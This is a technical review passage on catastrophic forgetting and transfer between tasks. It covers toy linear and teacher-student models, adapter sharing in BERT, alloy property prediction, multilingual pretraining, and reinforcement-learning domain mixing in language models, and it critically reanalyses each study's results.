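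The backbone with a single activation b · x shows how much the missing gradient matters. The inputs and target directions are the same as before, with cosine ρ between w₁ and w₂. After task 1, b equals w₁ and the head weight is 1. Now train on task 2 alone, with a second head that starts as a copy of the first. With small steps, b turns until it equals w₂. Task 1's head has not changed, so it outputs w₂ · x where it should output w₁ · x. Its error, as a fraction of its label variance, is

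‖w₁ − w₂‖² = 2(1 − ρ).

Under joint training, each task would have lost (1 − ρ)/2, a quarter of what task 1 loses when the tasks are trained in sequence. At ρ = 0.9, task 1 loses 20% in sequence and 5% under joint training. At ρ = 0.5, the losses are 100% and 25%, so after sequential training its old head does no better than always predicting zero. The rotation of b that fits task 2 also causes task 1's loss, so reusing the feature overwrites it.

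Task 1 can also lose performance while its feature survives, if training on task 2 makes the feature too strong for task 1's head. For example, when the tasks are identical but the second head starts at 0.5, b grows to about 1.2 times its length, so task 1's output is 20% too large and its loss is 4%. Refitting task 1's head would remove this loss, but in the earlier example it would only reduce the loss from 20% to 19%. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* makes the same distinction between a feature's remaining capacity and its alignment with the readout.

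### Forgetting at intermediate similarity

With only one activation, forgetting falls steadily as the tasks become more similar. Image classifiers gave the first sign that larger networks can behave differently. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, and then to distinguish a second pair of classes. It forgot less when the second pair were also objects than when they were animals. In another experiment, similarity increased forgetting instead. The network first learned four classes, two animals and two objects, and a second task with two new objects then did more damage to the old object classes than to the animals.

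They argue that similarity depends on how the network represents the images. A network that has seen only ships and trucks has not been trained to distinguish animals from objects, so an animal task uses overlapping features. The four-class network has learned to separate the two groups, so training on objects hardly changes its animal features. When the researchers added a third class of assorted other images to the first task, which encouraged this separation, the network forgot less. They also blended the images and labels of a second task with those of the first in varying proportions, and forgetting was worst for intermediate blends.

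A simple model shows why both extremes are safe. Freeze the features after task 1 and train only the final layer, which both tasks share. One step on task 2 changes the output for an old image x by

−η × the sum, over new images x′, of Θ(x, x′) × (the slope of the loss at x′),

where Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of the two images' features. If the new images use features orthogonal to the old ones, Θ is zero. If the new data are the same as the old, the slopes are already close to zero. Forgetting requires both overlap and something left to correct. The model needs the shared final layer, because frozen features with separate heads could not forget anything, though Ramasesh and colleagues extend it to separate heads.

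Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found the same pattern in a network small enough to describe with equations. This student network learned two tasks in turn, each labeled by a different teacher network with one hidden unit. The student had two hidden units with an S-shaped activation function and a separate head for each task, so it had room to learn both perfectly. The researchers controlled task similarity through V, the cosine between the teachers' input weights. Each training step used a new random input, and training switched to the second teacher after a million steps.

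At V = 0, the error on task 1 stayed flat for a while after the switch and then rose a little. At V = 1, it rose immediately but recovered to a low level. It rose most at intermediate V. The early rise for identical tasks probably comes from the untrained second head, as in the example where b grew too long. Ramasesh and colleagues found that training the new head alone for a few epochs before training the rest reduced forgetting in their networks.

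Just after the switch, students learned task 2 faster if the two tasks were more similar (higher V). All of them then reached a plateau, and only those whose tasks were nearly orthogonal left it and kept improving. The others would have learned task 2 without difficulty if they had started from random weights instead of weights trained on a related task.

### Re-using a trained unit or activating a spare one

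In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) followed both hidden units through the switch between tasks to find out why forgetting is worst at intermediate task similarity. The title refers to Abraham Maslow's remark that a person whose only tool is a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail.

During task 1, one of the student's units aligns with the first teacher and the other stays almost inactive. After the switch to task 2, the student can learn the second teacher by rotating the trained unit, growing the inactive one, or both. Growing only the inactive unit would preserve what the student learned in task 1.

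Gradient descent does not reliably reach that solution. The higher V was, the faster the trained unit moved after the switch, and the more slowly the spare unit grew. The update rules suggest why. When V is high, the trained unit's output already correlates with the new labels, so its weight in the new head grows quickly, which increases the gradient on the unit's input weights. The spare unit outputs almost nothing, so the gradient on its head weight is small.

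The damage from re-use, however, falls as V increases. Turning the trained unit fully to the second teacher would ruin task 1 at V = 0 and do no harm at V = 1. As a rough approximation, suppose that the amount of turning is proportional to V and the damage per unit of turning is proportional to 1 − V. Forgetting is then proportional to V(1 − V), which is zero at V = 0 and V = 1 and largest at V = 0.5.

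| Overlap V | Trained unit after the switch | Spare unit | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | moves slightly, then returns | aligns with the second teacher | small |
| Intermediate | turns away from the first teacher | grows part of the way | largest |
| 1 | moves briefly, then returns | stays almost inactive | small |

A similar trade-off appeared in a two-layer network that sorted photographs of clothing. The researchers measured each unit's importance by switching it off and recording how much the error rose. One or two units accounted for most of the network's performance on the first task, and those units tended to be more important for the second task when the two datasets were more alike. The researchers varied similarity by blending the datasets, which changes the inputs and labels together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

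*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves a related result for a network whose units already represent features for several tasks. If training continues on only one task, units that represent another task's feature can switch to the trained task's feature, provided they start out sufficiently aligned with it. They reach it no later than the units already assigned to it, and they lose their old feature in the process.

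The 2022 explanation assumes that the student specialises during task 1 and so has a spare unit. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, show that specialisation depends on the initial weights. If the two units start with equal head weights, both learn the first teacher and then turn to the second. Forgetting then falls steadily with similarity, as it does with one activation. A specialised student can show the same steady fall if its new head starts with large and uneven weights, which push it towards re-use. Earlier work had linked specialisation to the choice of activation function, but Jarvis and colleagues made ReLU students specialise, and students with S-shaped activations fail to, just by changing the initial weights.

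Their analysis of linear networks explains the role of uneven weights. Hidden units compete to fit the data, and a unit whose head weight is large relative to its input weights learns faster. If one unit is fast enough, it fits the labels before the other unit's weights begin to change. The theory covers only a student with two hidden units and a teacher with one, but a task built from handwritten digits gave qualitatively similar results.

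Forgetting does not peak at intermediate task similarity in every experiment. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), forgetting rose steadily with the number of classes in a later task that were absent from the first, with four other tasks in between. Tasks with no class in common can still use many of the same features, so the experiment may never have reached the dissimilar end where forgetting falls again. The paper's theory could not have predicted a peak either, because it gives an upper bound on forgetting that never falls as the tasks become less similar. In another of the paper's experiments, placing two similar tasks close together in a sequence of six reduced forgetting.

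One remedy, replay, mixes examples from task 1 into the training on task 2, which restores the missing task 1 gradient. In the two-unit student, replay worked very well when the teachers were identical or orthogonal, but poorly at intermediate overlap, even at the highest mixing rate that Lee and colleagues tried. Resetting the student to random weights and then training on both tasks gave better results on both. The missing data are therefore only part of the problem at intermediate overlap, where the weights learned on task 1 are also a bad starting point for learning both tasks.

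Elastic weight consolidation needs no old data. It adds a penalty to task 2's loss,

(λ/2) × the sum of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after task 1 and Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was to task 1. The penalty holds the trained unit in place, so the student has to activate the spare one. This beat replay at intermediate overlap, though replay was far better at the extremes.

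The method works only when the student has specialised. Jarvis and colleagues found that when both units had learned task 1 redundantly, the penalty gave them equal importance. A strong penalty then prevented the student from learning task 2, and a weak one let it forget task 1. With a specialised student, a range of penalty strengths gave low error on both tasks.

Spare capacity alone does not prevent forgetting, because training may not use it. Ramasesh and colleagues varied the size of their image classifiers roughly tenfold and saw almost no change in forgetting, but Lee and colleagues cite later work in which wider and shallower networks forgot less.

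### Feature similarity and readout similarity

The cosine V compares only the features that two tasks need, but tasks can also be similar in how they use their features. In an example from Lee, Goldt and Saxe, classifying handwritten digits as odd or even and classifying them as small or large could use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could use the same readout.

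Lee, Goldt and Saxe varied feature similarity and readout similarity independently in wide networks with a separate head for each task. For a given total of the two, forgetting was worst when they were about equal. Orthogonal features with identical readouts gave the smallest peak in forgetting, but after long training, identical tasks caused the least forgetting because their interference is only temporary. When the features were identical, readout similarity also affected how well the student network learned task 2, even though the new head was separate. They suggest that the first task's readout influences which hidden weights the student settles on.

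Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, derives exact formulas for a simpler case, a linear network that uses the same output weights for both tasks. For example, suppose each task has one input direction, so that task 1 requires the output z₁ for the input u₁ and task 2 requires z₂ for u₂, where all four vectors have length 1. The feature similarity ρₐ is the cosine between u₁ and u₂, and the readout similarity ρ_b is the cosine between z₁ and z₂.

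After task 1, the network turns u₁ into z₁ and ignores everything at right angles to u₁. Given u₂, it therefore outputs ρₐz₁ instead of z₂, with squared error 1 − 2ρₐρ_b + ρₐ². An untrained network outputs zero and has error 1, so the benefit of having learned task 1 is

transfer = ρₐ(2ρ_b − ρₐ).

Training on task 2 then corrects the output for u₂, and u₁ receives a fraction ρₐ of that correction. Task 1's new error is ρₐ² times the error that the network had to correct on task 2. Its remaining advantage over an untrained network is

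retention = 1 − ρₐ²(1 − 2ρₐρ_b + ρₐ²).

Hiratani proves that these formulas also hold for tasks with many hidden variables, as long as there are far fewer of them than inputs.

| Feature similarity ρₐ | Readout similarity ρ_b | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

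Transfer and retention are both worst when tasks have similar features but dissimilar readouts. Dissimilar features with similar readouts do little harm, because training on inputs that don't overlap with the old ones doesn't change the old outputs. Hiratani found the same asymmetry with handwritten digits. Shuffling the pixels between tasks left retention high, but changing the mapping to the outputs pushed both transfer and retention below the level of an untrained network.

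When the readouts are identical, forgetting equals ρₐ²(1 − ρₐ)², the square of the rough formula for the two-unit student. It peaks at about 6% when ρₐ = 0.5. As in the frozen-feature model, overlapping inputs and an error left to correct are enough to produce this peak. The network has no hidden units to re-use or activate, so a peak at intermediate similarity does not always need specialised units.

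Hiratani's worst case arises partly because the tasks share output weights. At ρₐ = 1 and ρ_b = 0, the same input has to produce two different outputs, which no network can do without information about which task it is performing. With separate heads, the second task would only need a new head. This is probably why Lee, Goldt and Saxe found the worst forgetting when the two similarities were about equal, rather than when the features matched and the readouts differed.

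Switching off a different random set of inputs for each task is one way to indicate which task the network is performing. If a fraction α of the inputs stays on, the effective feature similarity falls from ρₐ to αρₐ. For ρₐ = 1 and ρ_b = 0.5, keeping half the inputs raises transfer from 0 to 0.25 and retention from 0 to 0.81. But for ρₐ = 0.5 and ρ_b = 1, the same change cuts transfer from 0.75 to 0.44 because it removes useful overlap.

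Hiratani also reports that a fuller version of elastic weight consolidation, which accounts for interactions between weights, gives perfect retention without reducing transfer. The penalty cannot affect transfer by definition, because transfer here means the improvement on task 2 before any training on task 2, and the penalty acts only during that training.

### When the responses do not matter

Readouts can affect transfer differently when tasks are trained jointly. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*, analysed deep linear networks that learned two tasks at the same time from noisy labels, with separate outputs for each task. Transfer depended on how strong each task's signal was relative to the noise and on how well the two tasks' input features aligned, but not on the output patterns that the tasks required.

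The separate outputs explain this. If every response in task B changes by the same rotation, task B's head can rotate its weights to match. The gradients that reach the shared layer then stay the same, so the rotation cannot affect task A. In Hiratani's network, both tasks use the same outputs, so rotating one task's responses changes whether they agree with the weights the other task depends on.

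The two papers also measure transfer differently. Lampinen and Ganguli compare the best test error that task A reaches in joint training with the best it reaches alone. In their theory, a task with signal strength 0.84 is impossible to learn alone because its signal is lost in the noise, but a strong, well-aligned partner makes it learnable. At strength 3, an aligned partner helps and a poorly aligned one hurts. At strength 100, a partner has little effect, and it hurts unless it is very closely aligned. Hiratani's data are noiseless and unlimited, so a second task cannot help by averaging out errors. Negative transfer in that setting means a worse starting point on task 2, which further training can correct.

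The readout cosine mattered in Milanesio and colleagues' joint training. For linear units that read the same orthogonal features, it equals the cosine between the tasks' target directions, which is a form of input alignment, so this result is not an exception.

### Overlap with what the network learned first

*Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025) compares learning a second task after a first with learning it from scratch. A deep linear network, starting from tiny weights, first learns a source task from unlimited data. Its features collapse onto a single direction, the source rule's. The network then sees n target examples with d inputs each, and the angle between the target and source rules is θ.

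If the researchers freeze the features and train only the head, the network can't represent the part of the target rule that lies outside the source direction, so an error of sin²θ remains no matter how many examples it trains on. If they finetune all the weights and n is less than d, the examples determine the rule along only some directions, and the network keeps the source rule along the rest. The squared distance between the source and target rules is 2 − 2 cos θ. A network trained from scratch has zeros along those remaining directions instead, and the squared distance from zero to the target rule is 1. Finetuning therefore helps only if cos θ is above ½. Once n exceeds d, the examples determine the whole rule and the starting point no longer matters.

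The table applies their formulas to 500 inputs and label noise of standard deviation 0.2.

| cos θ | Target examples | From scratch | Frozen features | Finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 250 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 250 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

The paper does not measure forgetting, but it can be calculated from the same model. Without label noise, finetuning on 250 examples at cos θ = 0.8 halves the target error from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the source error from 0 to 0.2. The two errors always add up to 0.4, so any reduction in target error raises the source error by the same amount.

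Tahir and colleagues also prove that common measures of the distance between two datasets need not predict transfer, because transfer depends on which features the network learned. Experiments that froze the features of ReLU networks showed a similar pattern of where transfer helps and hurts. Part of the apparent benefit comes from a weak baseline. Near n = d, frozen features beat training from scratch even when orthogonal to the target rule, because the unregularised single-task fit is extremely noisy there. This benefit disappeared in simulations that regularised the single-task fit.

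### People learning two tasks

People show a similar trade-off between learning a new task quickly and keeping an old one. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference during continual learning* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Holton, Braun and colleagues had people and neural networks learn a task A, then a task B, then return to A. When B's rule resembled A's, both learned B more easily but made more errors when they returned to A.

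Some people, whom the researchers call lumpers, gained more from the first rule when learning the second but suffered more interference afterwards. Others, called splitters, avoided the interference but gained less. Networks whose features changed a great deal during training behaved like lumpers, and networks whose features hardly changed behaved like splitters. In people, the link between re-using a rule and interference is only a correlation, because nobody assigned them to re-use one. The networks give better evidence that re-use is the cause, because the researchers controlled how much their features changed.

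Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, taught people a spatial task and a conceptual task whose underlying structures were either similar or different. When people alternated between the tasks, they did worse if the structures were similar. When they learned one task and then the other, similarity improved performance and transfer, but only for those who learned the conceptual task first. A neural network model reproduced these results.

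In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues found that people did worse on two tasks with similar structures than on two with different ones. Magnetic recordings of their brain activity showed correlated patterns for the similar tasks and anticorrelated patterns for the different ones. With practice, the performance gap shrank and the patterns for the similar tasks moved towards anticorrelation. A neural network likewise needed more iterations to make its representations orthogonal when trained on similar tasks than on different ones.

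## Shared backbones in practice

In networks trained on real tasks, all of these mechanisms act at once. A new task brings data, takes up capacity, adds gradients and changes how often the other tasks are updated. Early work on images measured the net result without separating the causes. Standley and colleagues, for example, could find the best groups of vision tasks by training every subset, but could not tell from these experiments why a group worked. Some newer studies vary capacity, data or model size while keeping the tasks the same, which can rule out some explanations.

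### One adapter or several

Khan tested the capacity account on the language model BERT by freezing its original weights and training only the task heads and LoRA adapters. An adapter replaces a frozen weight matrix W with W + BA, where A turns a layer's 768 activations into r numbers and B turns those r numbers back into 768. At rank r = 8, A and B together have 12,288 weights, while W has 589,824. Tasks that share an adapter must all pass their changes through the same r numbers, so the rank is a convenient measure of shared capacity.

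The main dataset, GoEmotions, consists of texts labelled with emotions. Khan took the twelve most frequent labels, such as anger and gratitude, and treated each as a yes-or-no task. Khan then compared one adapter shared by all the tasks, six adapters that each served a cluster of tasks with similar gradients, and a private adapter for each task, keeping the total rank the same. As a control, Khan also split the tasks at random into groups of the same sizes as the clusters.

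Clustered adapters outperformed the fully shared adapter. At total ranks from 8 to 32, the clustered adapters had an average AUC between 0.80 and 0.82, compared with 0.60 to 0.74 for the shared adapter, where 0.5 is chance. At rank 12, clustering raised the AUC for amusement from 0.56 to 0.81. It lowered the AUC for optimism from 0.65 to 0.59, but this change was smaller than the uncertainty.

Khan attributes the difference to tasks competing for limited capacity, but the shared adapter's AUC fell from 0.74 at rank 4 to 0.60 at rank 24. If limited capacity were the cause, the extra rank should have helped, because a rank-24 adapter can represent everything a rank-4 adapter can. An earlier version of the experiment gives stronger evidence against this explanation. Each row below averages five runs, except the random groups, which had 55.

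| Arrangement | Total rank | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | 4 | 0.725 |
| One shared adapter | 12 | 0.738 |
| Clusters chosen by gradient similarity | 12 | 0.827 |
| Random groups | 12 | 0.824 |
| Private adapters | 12 | 0.830 |
| One shared adapter, trained with GradNorm | 4 | 0.894 |
| One shared adapter, trained with PCGrad | 4 | 0.903 |

A single shared adapter of rank 4 reached 0.90 when Khan changed how training combined the tasks' gradients, beating every arrangement of several adapters with a third of their total rank. Four dimensions were therefore enough, but ordinary training had failed to find good weights for them.

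The cause of the failure is less certain. GradNorm adjusts loss weights to balance the lengths of the gradients without changing their directions, yet it did almost as well as PCGrad. Unequal gradient lengths are therefore at least as plausible a cause as gradient conflict. An undertuned shared adapter could also be the cause, because the choice of learning rates strongly affected Xin and colleagues' comparisons.

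The random groups also weaken the case for clustering by similarity. In the main experiment at rank 8, random groups averaged 0.800 and Khan's clusters 0.821, compared with 0.708 for the shared adapter. Random grouping thus gave about four fifths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from splitting the tasks up, and much less from which tasks stayed together. Four of the 45 random partitions did at least as well as the clusters (empirical p = 0.089).

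Khan also estimated Δ, the leftover dependence among the labels, by applying the Gaussian formula for total correlation to the twelve tasks' errors on validation texts. Khan reports a lower Δ for clustered adapters than for a shared one at every rank from 8 up. A separate test varied the number of clusters at rank 8, with five seeds each:

| Clusters | Average AUC | Estimated Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.695 | 0.233 |
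| 3 | 0.715 | 0.223 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.234 |
| 5 | 0.807 | 0.229 |
| 6 | 0.813 | 0.207 |

Going from two clusters to six lowered the leftover coupling, Δ, by 11%, but a lower Δ is a poor guide to which arrangement predicts best. The largest gain in AUC, between three and four clusters, came with a slight rise in Δ. With another clustering method, two clusters gave the highest Δ in the test, 0.269, but a better AUC (0.760) than the two-cluster arrangement in the table.

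Khan repeated the comparison on eight tasks from the GLUE language tests, with ten seeds at most ranks. At every rank from 2 to 64, the shared adapter scored between 0.709 and 0.715, clustered adapters between 0.720 and 0.723, and private ones between 0.720 and 0.730. Raising the rank made almost no difference to the shared adapter, so capacity does not explain this gap either. Khan suggests that clustering gained less here because the GLUE tasks have less in common. But by the capacity inequality, unrelated tasks should suffer most from sharing a small adapter, and so gain most from separation.

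### Alloy properties with unequal data

Kang trained small networks to predict three properties of metal alloys from their composition: electrical resistivity, hardness, and whether the alloy forms a glass-like (amorphous) solid. The shared backbone took 21 inputs and had two layers of 128 units. The baselines were separate networks of similar size, and each comparison used five seeds. Kang had 52,388 measurements of resistivity but only 800 of hardness and 840 of amorphous formation, mostly from different alloys.

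Joint training lowered R² for both resistivity and hardness, as described earlier. In a version of the joint network with an added module for passing predictions between tasks, recall (the share of amorphous alloys identified) rose from 0.617 to 0.722, but AUC fell from 0.923 to 0.912, so this network was no better at ranking alloys. It mainly classified more of them as amorphous, and lowering the separate network's decision threshold could have had a similar effect.

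The drop in performance on resistivity is also less certain than it looks. In a later experiment with the same three tasks, the joint network had an R² of 0.897, the same as the separate network in the main comparison.

Kang cites angles of 66° to 75° as evidence of misaligned gradients, but calculated them from the slopes of two formulas, not from the network. The formulas are c(1 − c) for resistivity and a power of c for hardness, where c is the concentration of an element. When hardness is modelled as √c, the angle of 66.5° must be an artefact of numerical integration, because the squared slope of √c has an infinite integral and the exact angle is 90°.

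Kang also measured the cosine similarity between the tasks' gradients during training. It averaged −0.0002 for resistivity and hardness, with a standard deviation of 0.028, and 0.002 for the other two pairs. The first value is indistinguishable from zero, though Kang takes it as a sign of slight conflict.

A cosine near zero can still matter if one gradient is much longer than the other. Let g₁ be the resistivity gradient, g₂ the hardness gradient and c now their cosine. To first order, a joint step lowers the hardness loss by

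η‖g₂‖² × (1 + c‖g₁‖/‖g₂‖).

If g₁ is 30 times as long as g₂, a cosine of −0.03 cancels 90% of the progress on hardness in that step, while a cosine of +0.03 nearly doubles it. If the cosine is positive as often as negative, these effects cancel over many steps, so an average cosine of zero cannot explain a lasting loss by itself. The loss has to come from something the average leaves out, such as the curvature term, which can do harm even when the gradients are orthogonal.

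This calculation also suggests why PCGrad could help hardness so much when the average conflict was zero. PCGrad removes the harmful steps and keeps the helpful ones. In the example, with equal numbers of each, hardness would progress about 45% faster on average. This gives hardness more weight, which fits the drop in resistivity's R² from 0.874 to 0.852 under PCGrad. Kang does not report the gradient lengths, so this explanation is a guess.

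The measured cosines may also understate how related the tasks are, because most batches held at most one hardness example, so the hardness gradient was mostly noise. If the noise were ten times the magnitude of the signal, a true cosine of −0.5 would appear as about −0.05.

**What the data balance shows.** Kang's most informative experiment kept the tasks the same and reduced the number of resistivity measurements:

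| Resistivity measurements | Hardness R² in the joint network |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.830 |
| 5,000 | 0.866 |
| 10,000 | 0.845 |
| 25,000 | 0.756 |
| 52,388 | 0.668 |

The separate hardness network scored 0.832 in the main comparison, so joint training did no harm until resistivity had more than 10,000 measurements. Neither the physical laws behind the two properties nor the network changed between rows, so a mismatch between those laws cannot fully explain the harm, although Kang gives it a large role. As the resistivity data grew, the average batch went from roughly 9 hardness examples to about 0.5, which made hardness's updates rarer and noisier. Reducing the loss weight on hardness from about 65 to 10, which makes those noisy updates smaller, raised the R² for hardness from 0.694 to 0.761.

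In another experiment, Kang trained a backbone on resistivity alone, froze it and trained a new head for hardness. This network reached an R² of 0.860, compared with 0.868 for a network trained from scratch on hardness, a difference that was not statistically significant. The frozen features predicted hardness almost as well as features trained for it, which also suggests that the tasks could have shared a backbone with little loss of accuracy. Kang, however, concludes that resistivity features do not transfer.

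Kang also tried an auxiliary task that was certain to be related. A physical law gives an alloy's thermal conductivity as a constant divided by its resistivity, so Kang calculated conductivity from the resistivity data and trained on it in place of hardness. The R² for resistivity was 0.874, lower than the 0.897 with hardness as the auxiliary task. The calculated labels contain the same measurement errors as the originals, so they could not average out noise.

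### Languages in pretraining

Each language in a language model's training data is in effect a separate task, which predicts the next piece of text in that language. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models from about 10 million to 8 billion parameters, with one run per configuration. To measure transfer between two languages, they trained one model on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens (pieces of text) and another on an equal mixture of the target and a source language. They then counted how many tokens the bilingual model needed to reach the same loss on the target. The transfer score is

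2 − (tokens for the bilingual model) / (tokens for the single-language model).

A score of 0 means the bilingual model needed 84 billion tokens, half in the target language, so the source text neither helped nor hurt. A score of 1 would mean source-language text helped as much as target-language text. Both models had 2 billion parameters and the same multilingual vocabulary, so the score isolates the effect of the training text.

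Most language pairs interfered with each other. The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script, which by the formula means the bilingual model needed about 12% more target-language text than the single-language model. For languages with different scripts, the average was −0.39, or about 20% more text. The best pairs were closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of 30 target languages.

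Sharing a script mattered more for transfer than belonging to the same language family. Longpre and colleagues infer that positive transfer comes mainly from shared word pieces. That is plausible, but languages with a common script also tend to share borrowed words and subject matter, and the comparison does not separate these factors.

Transfer was often one-sided, as it was in Standley and colleagues' vision networks. Across all language pairs, the transfer score from A to B had a correlation of −0.11 with the score from B to A. Most of the pairs that helped each other about equally were related languages with the same script, such as French and Spanish.

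The researchers measured only about 80 of these scores directly, all between ten widely used languages. They estimated the rest with a statistical model, based on how each language's loss changed when they continued training a multilingual model on one other language. In cross-validation, the estimates explained 85% of the variance in the measured scores. One of the most striking results, that Urdu and Pashto interfere with every other language, relies on extrapolated estimates, because neither language was among the ten.

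**The cost of adding languages.** Longpre and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages and fitted the loss on each language with

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the target language, and L∞ the loss that no amount of scaling removes. The second term represents limited capacity and the third limited data. The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Going from one language to 50, with the same model size and the same text per language, therefore raises the capacity term by 54% and lowers the data term by 14%. Competition for capacity and the benefit of pooled data both appear in one formula, with opposite signs.

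These two effects nearly cancel in training computation. According to the fit, serving four times as many languages with no loss in quality takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, or about 3.84 times the computation. Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times the computation, so sharing saves only about 4%, although it leaves one model to store instead of four. The researchers sampled every language equally and did not account for repeated text. Their larger mixtures include languages with little text, such as Yoruba and Pashto, so some of the apparent penalty for adding languages may come from repetition.

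The same comparison can be made sequentially, by pretraining a model on many languages and then training it on one. At 2 billion parameters, a model that started from a multilingual checkpoint did better than one trained from scratch until the budget for the target language reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, after which the model trained from scratch did better. As in the linear models, a related starting point matters most when data are scarce. These budgets don't include the trillion tokens used to train the checkpoint.

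### Domains in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often improve a language model with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), researchers used this method on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to train one specialist in each of five domains for 400 steps and one mixed model on all five for 1,000 steps. For each domain, the table shows the scores of the model before reinforcement learning, the specialist, and the mixed model.

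| Benchmark | Before | Specialist | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| BFCL v3 (using tools) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

The mixed model trained for the equivalent of about 200 steps on each domain, half as many as a specialist, and scored about as well or better in every domain except coding. This is good evidence against severe interference. The size of the gains is less certain because the comparison uses only one training run of each kind.

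The gains look uncertain when broken down by problem. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with 64 attempts at each, the mixed model did better than the mathematics specialist on 12, worse on 9 and equally well on 9, according to the paper's table, though its text gives different counts. Three problems account for more than the whole average gain, including one where the success rate rose from 5% to 55%. On the other 27, the mixed model did slightly worse on average than the specialist. A second specialist trained with a different seed might have differed from the first by as much as the mixed model did.

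The choice of baseline also changes the result for science. On GPQA Diamond, the mixed model scored no lower than the science specialist, but nearly 5 points below the mathematics specialist, the best single-domain model, which scored 58.5.

Reinforcement learning changed about 30% of the weights in each specialist, and the sets of changed weights in any two specialists overlapped far more than chance would predict (0.47 compared with 0.18, where 1 is complete overlap). This may not mean that the domains used the same features, because the researchers counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.1% of its own size, and small weights pass that threshold more easily in any domain. The changes to the overlapping weights also pointed in slightly similar directions, most of all among mathematics, coding and science, which is better evidence of shared structure.

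The mixed model got worse at a skill that training did not target: judging whether its own reasoning supported a correct answer. Its average score was 58.1, compared with 83.3 before reinforcement learning and 77.0 to 91.1 for the specialists. The researchers attribute the drop to interference between domains. However, the mixed model also trained for two and a half times as many steps as any specialist, so longer training could be the cause.

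*To Mix or To Merge* concerns joint training, but the effects can be larger when a model trains on one domain after another. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower on science than a model trained on science alone. Training on mathematics first instead raised the science score 2.5 points above the same baseline. Because the domains are the same in both cases, a single similarity score for the pair could not predict both results. The drop looks like the forgetting that sequential training causes in smaller networks.

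Transfer between other domains is less consistent. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on logic puzzles often improved mathematics but often lowered coding scores, and combining two puzzle datasets made the drop in coding smaller. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,000 examples from each of six domains, separately and together. Mathematics, coding and science improved after training on other domains, while logic, program simulation and table reading improved meaningfully only with their own data. They argue that the first three are common in pretraining data, so any reinforcement learning can draw out skills the model already has, whereas the other three require it to learn something new.

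### Whether larger models interfere less

The best evidence that interference shrinks with size comes from multilingual models. Longpre and colleagues trained models of eleven sizes on selected language pairs. Larger models gained slightly more from helpful pairs, such as Spanish with Portuguese. For pairs that interfered, such as English text in a model learning Chinese, the transfer score moved closer to zero as the model grew. With longer training, the scores fell instead.

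Their formula for many languages implies the same trend. The penalty for adding languages is proportional to 1/N^α, where N is model size, and the published scaling figures imply that α is roughly 0.45. A model ten times as large would therefore have about a third of the penalty. Because the formula applies one rate to all languages, it could not reveal a pair for which interference persists. Urdu and Pashto are the obvious candidates, but their pairwise scores were estimated only at 2 billion parameters, and the comparison of language pairs across sizes did not include them.

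Increasing model size does not seem to create transfer between domains that lack it. Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiments with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and found very similar patterns. Logic, simulation and tables still needed their own training data in the larger model.

Extra capacity should not remove interference that has a cause other than limited capacity. Khan's shared adapter did no better at rank 64 than at rank 2 on the GLUE tasks. On GoEmotions, changing how training combined the gradients helped far more than increasing the rank. For Kang's alloys, the drop in hardness prediction performance disappeared when resistivity had fewer examples, even though the network was the same size.
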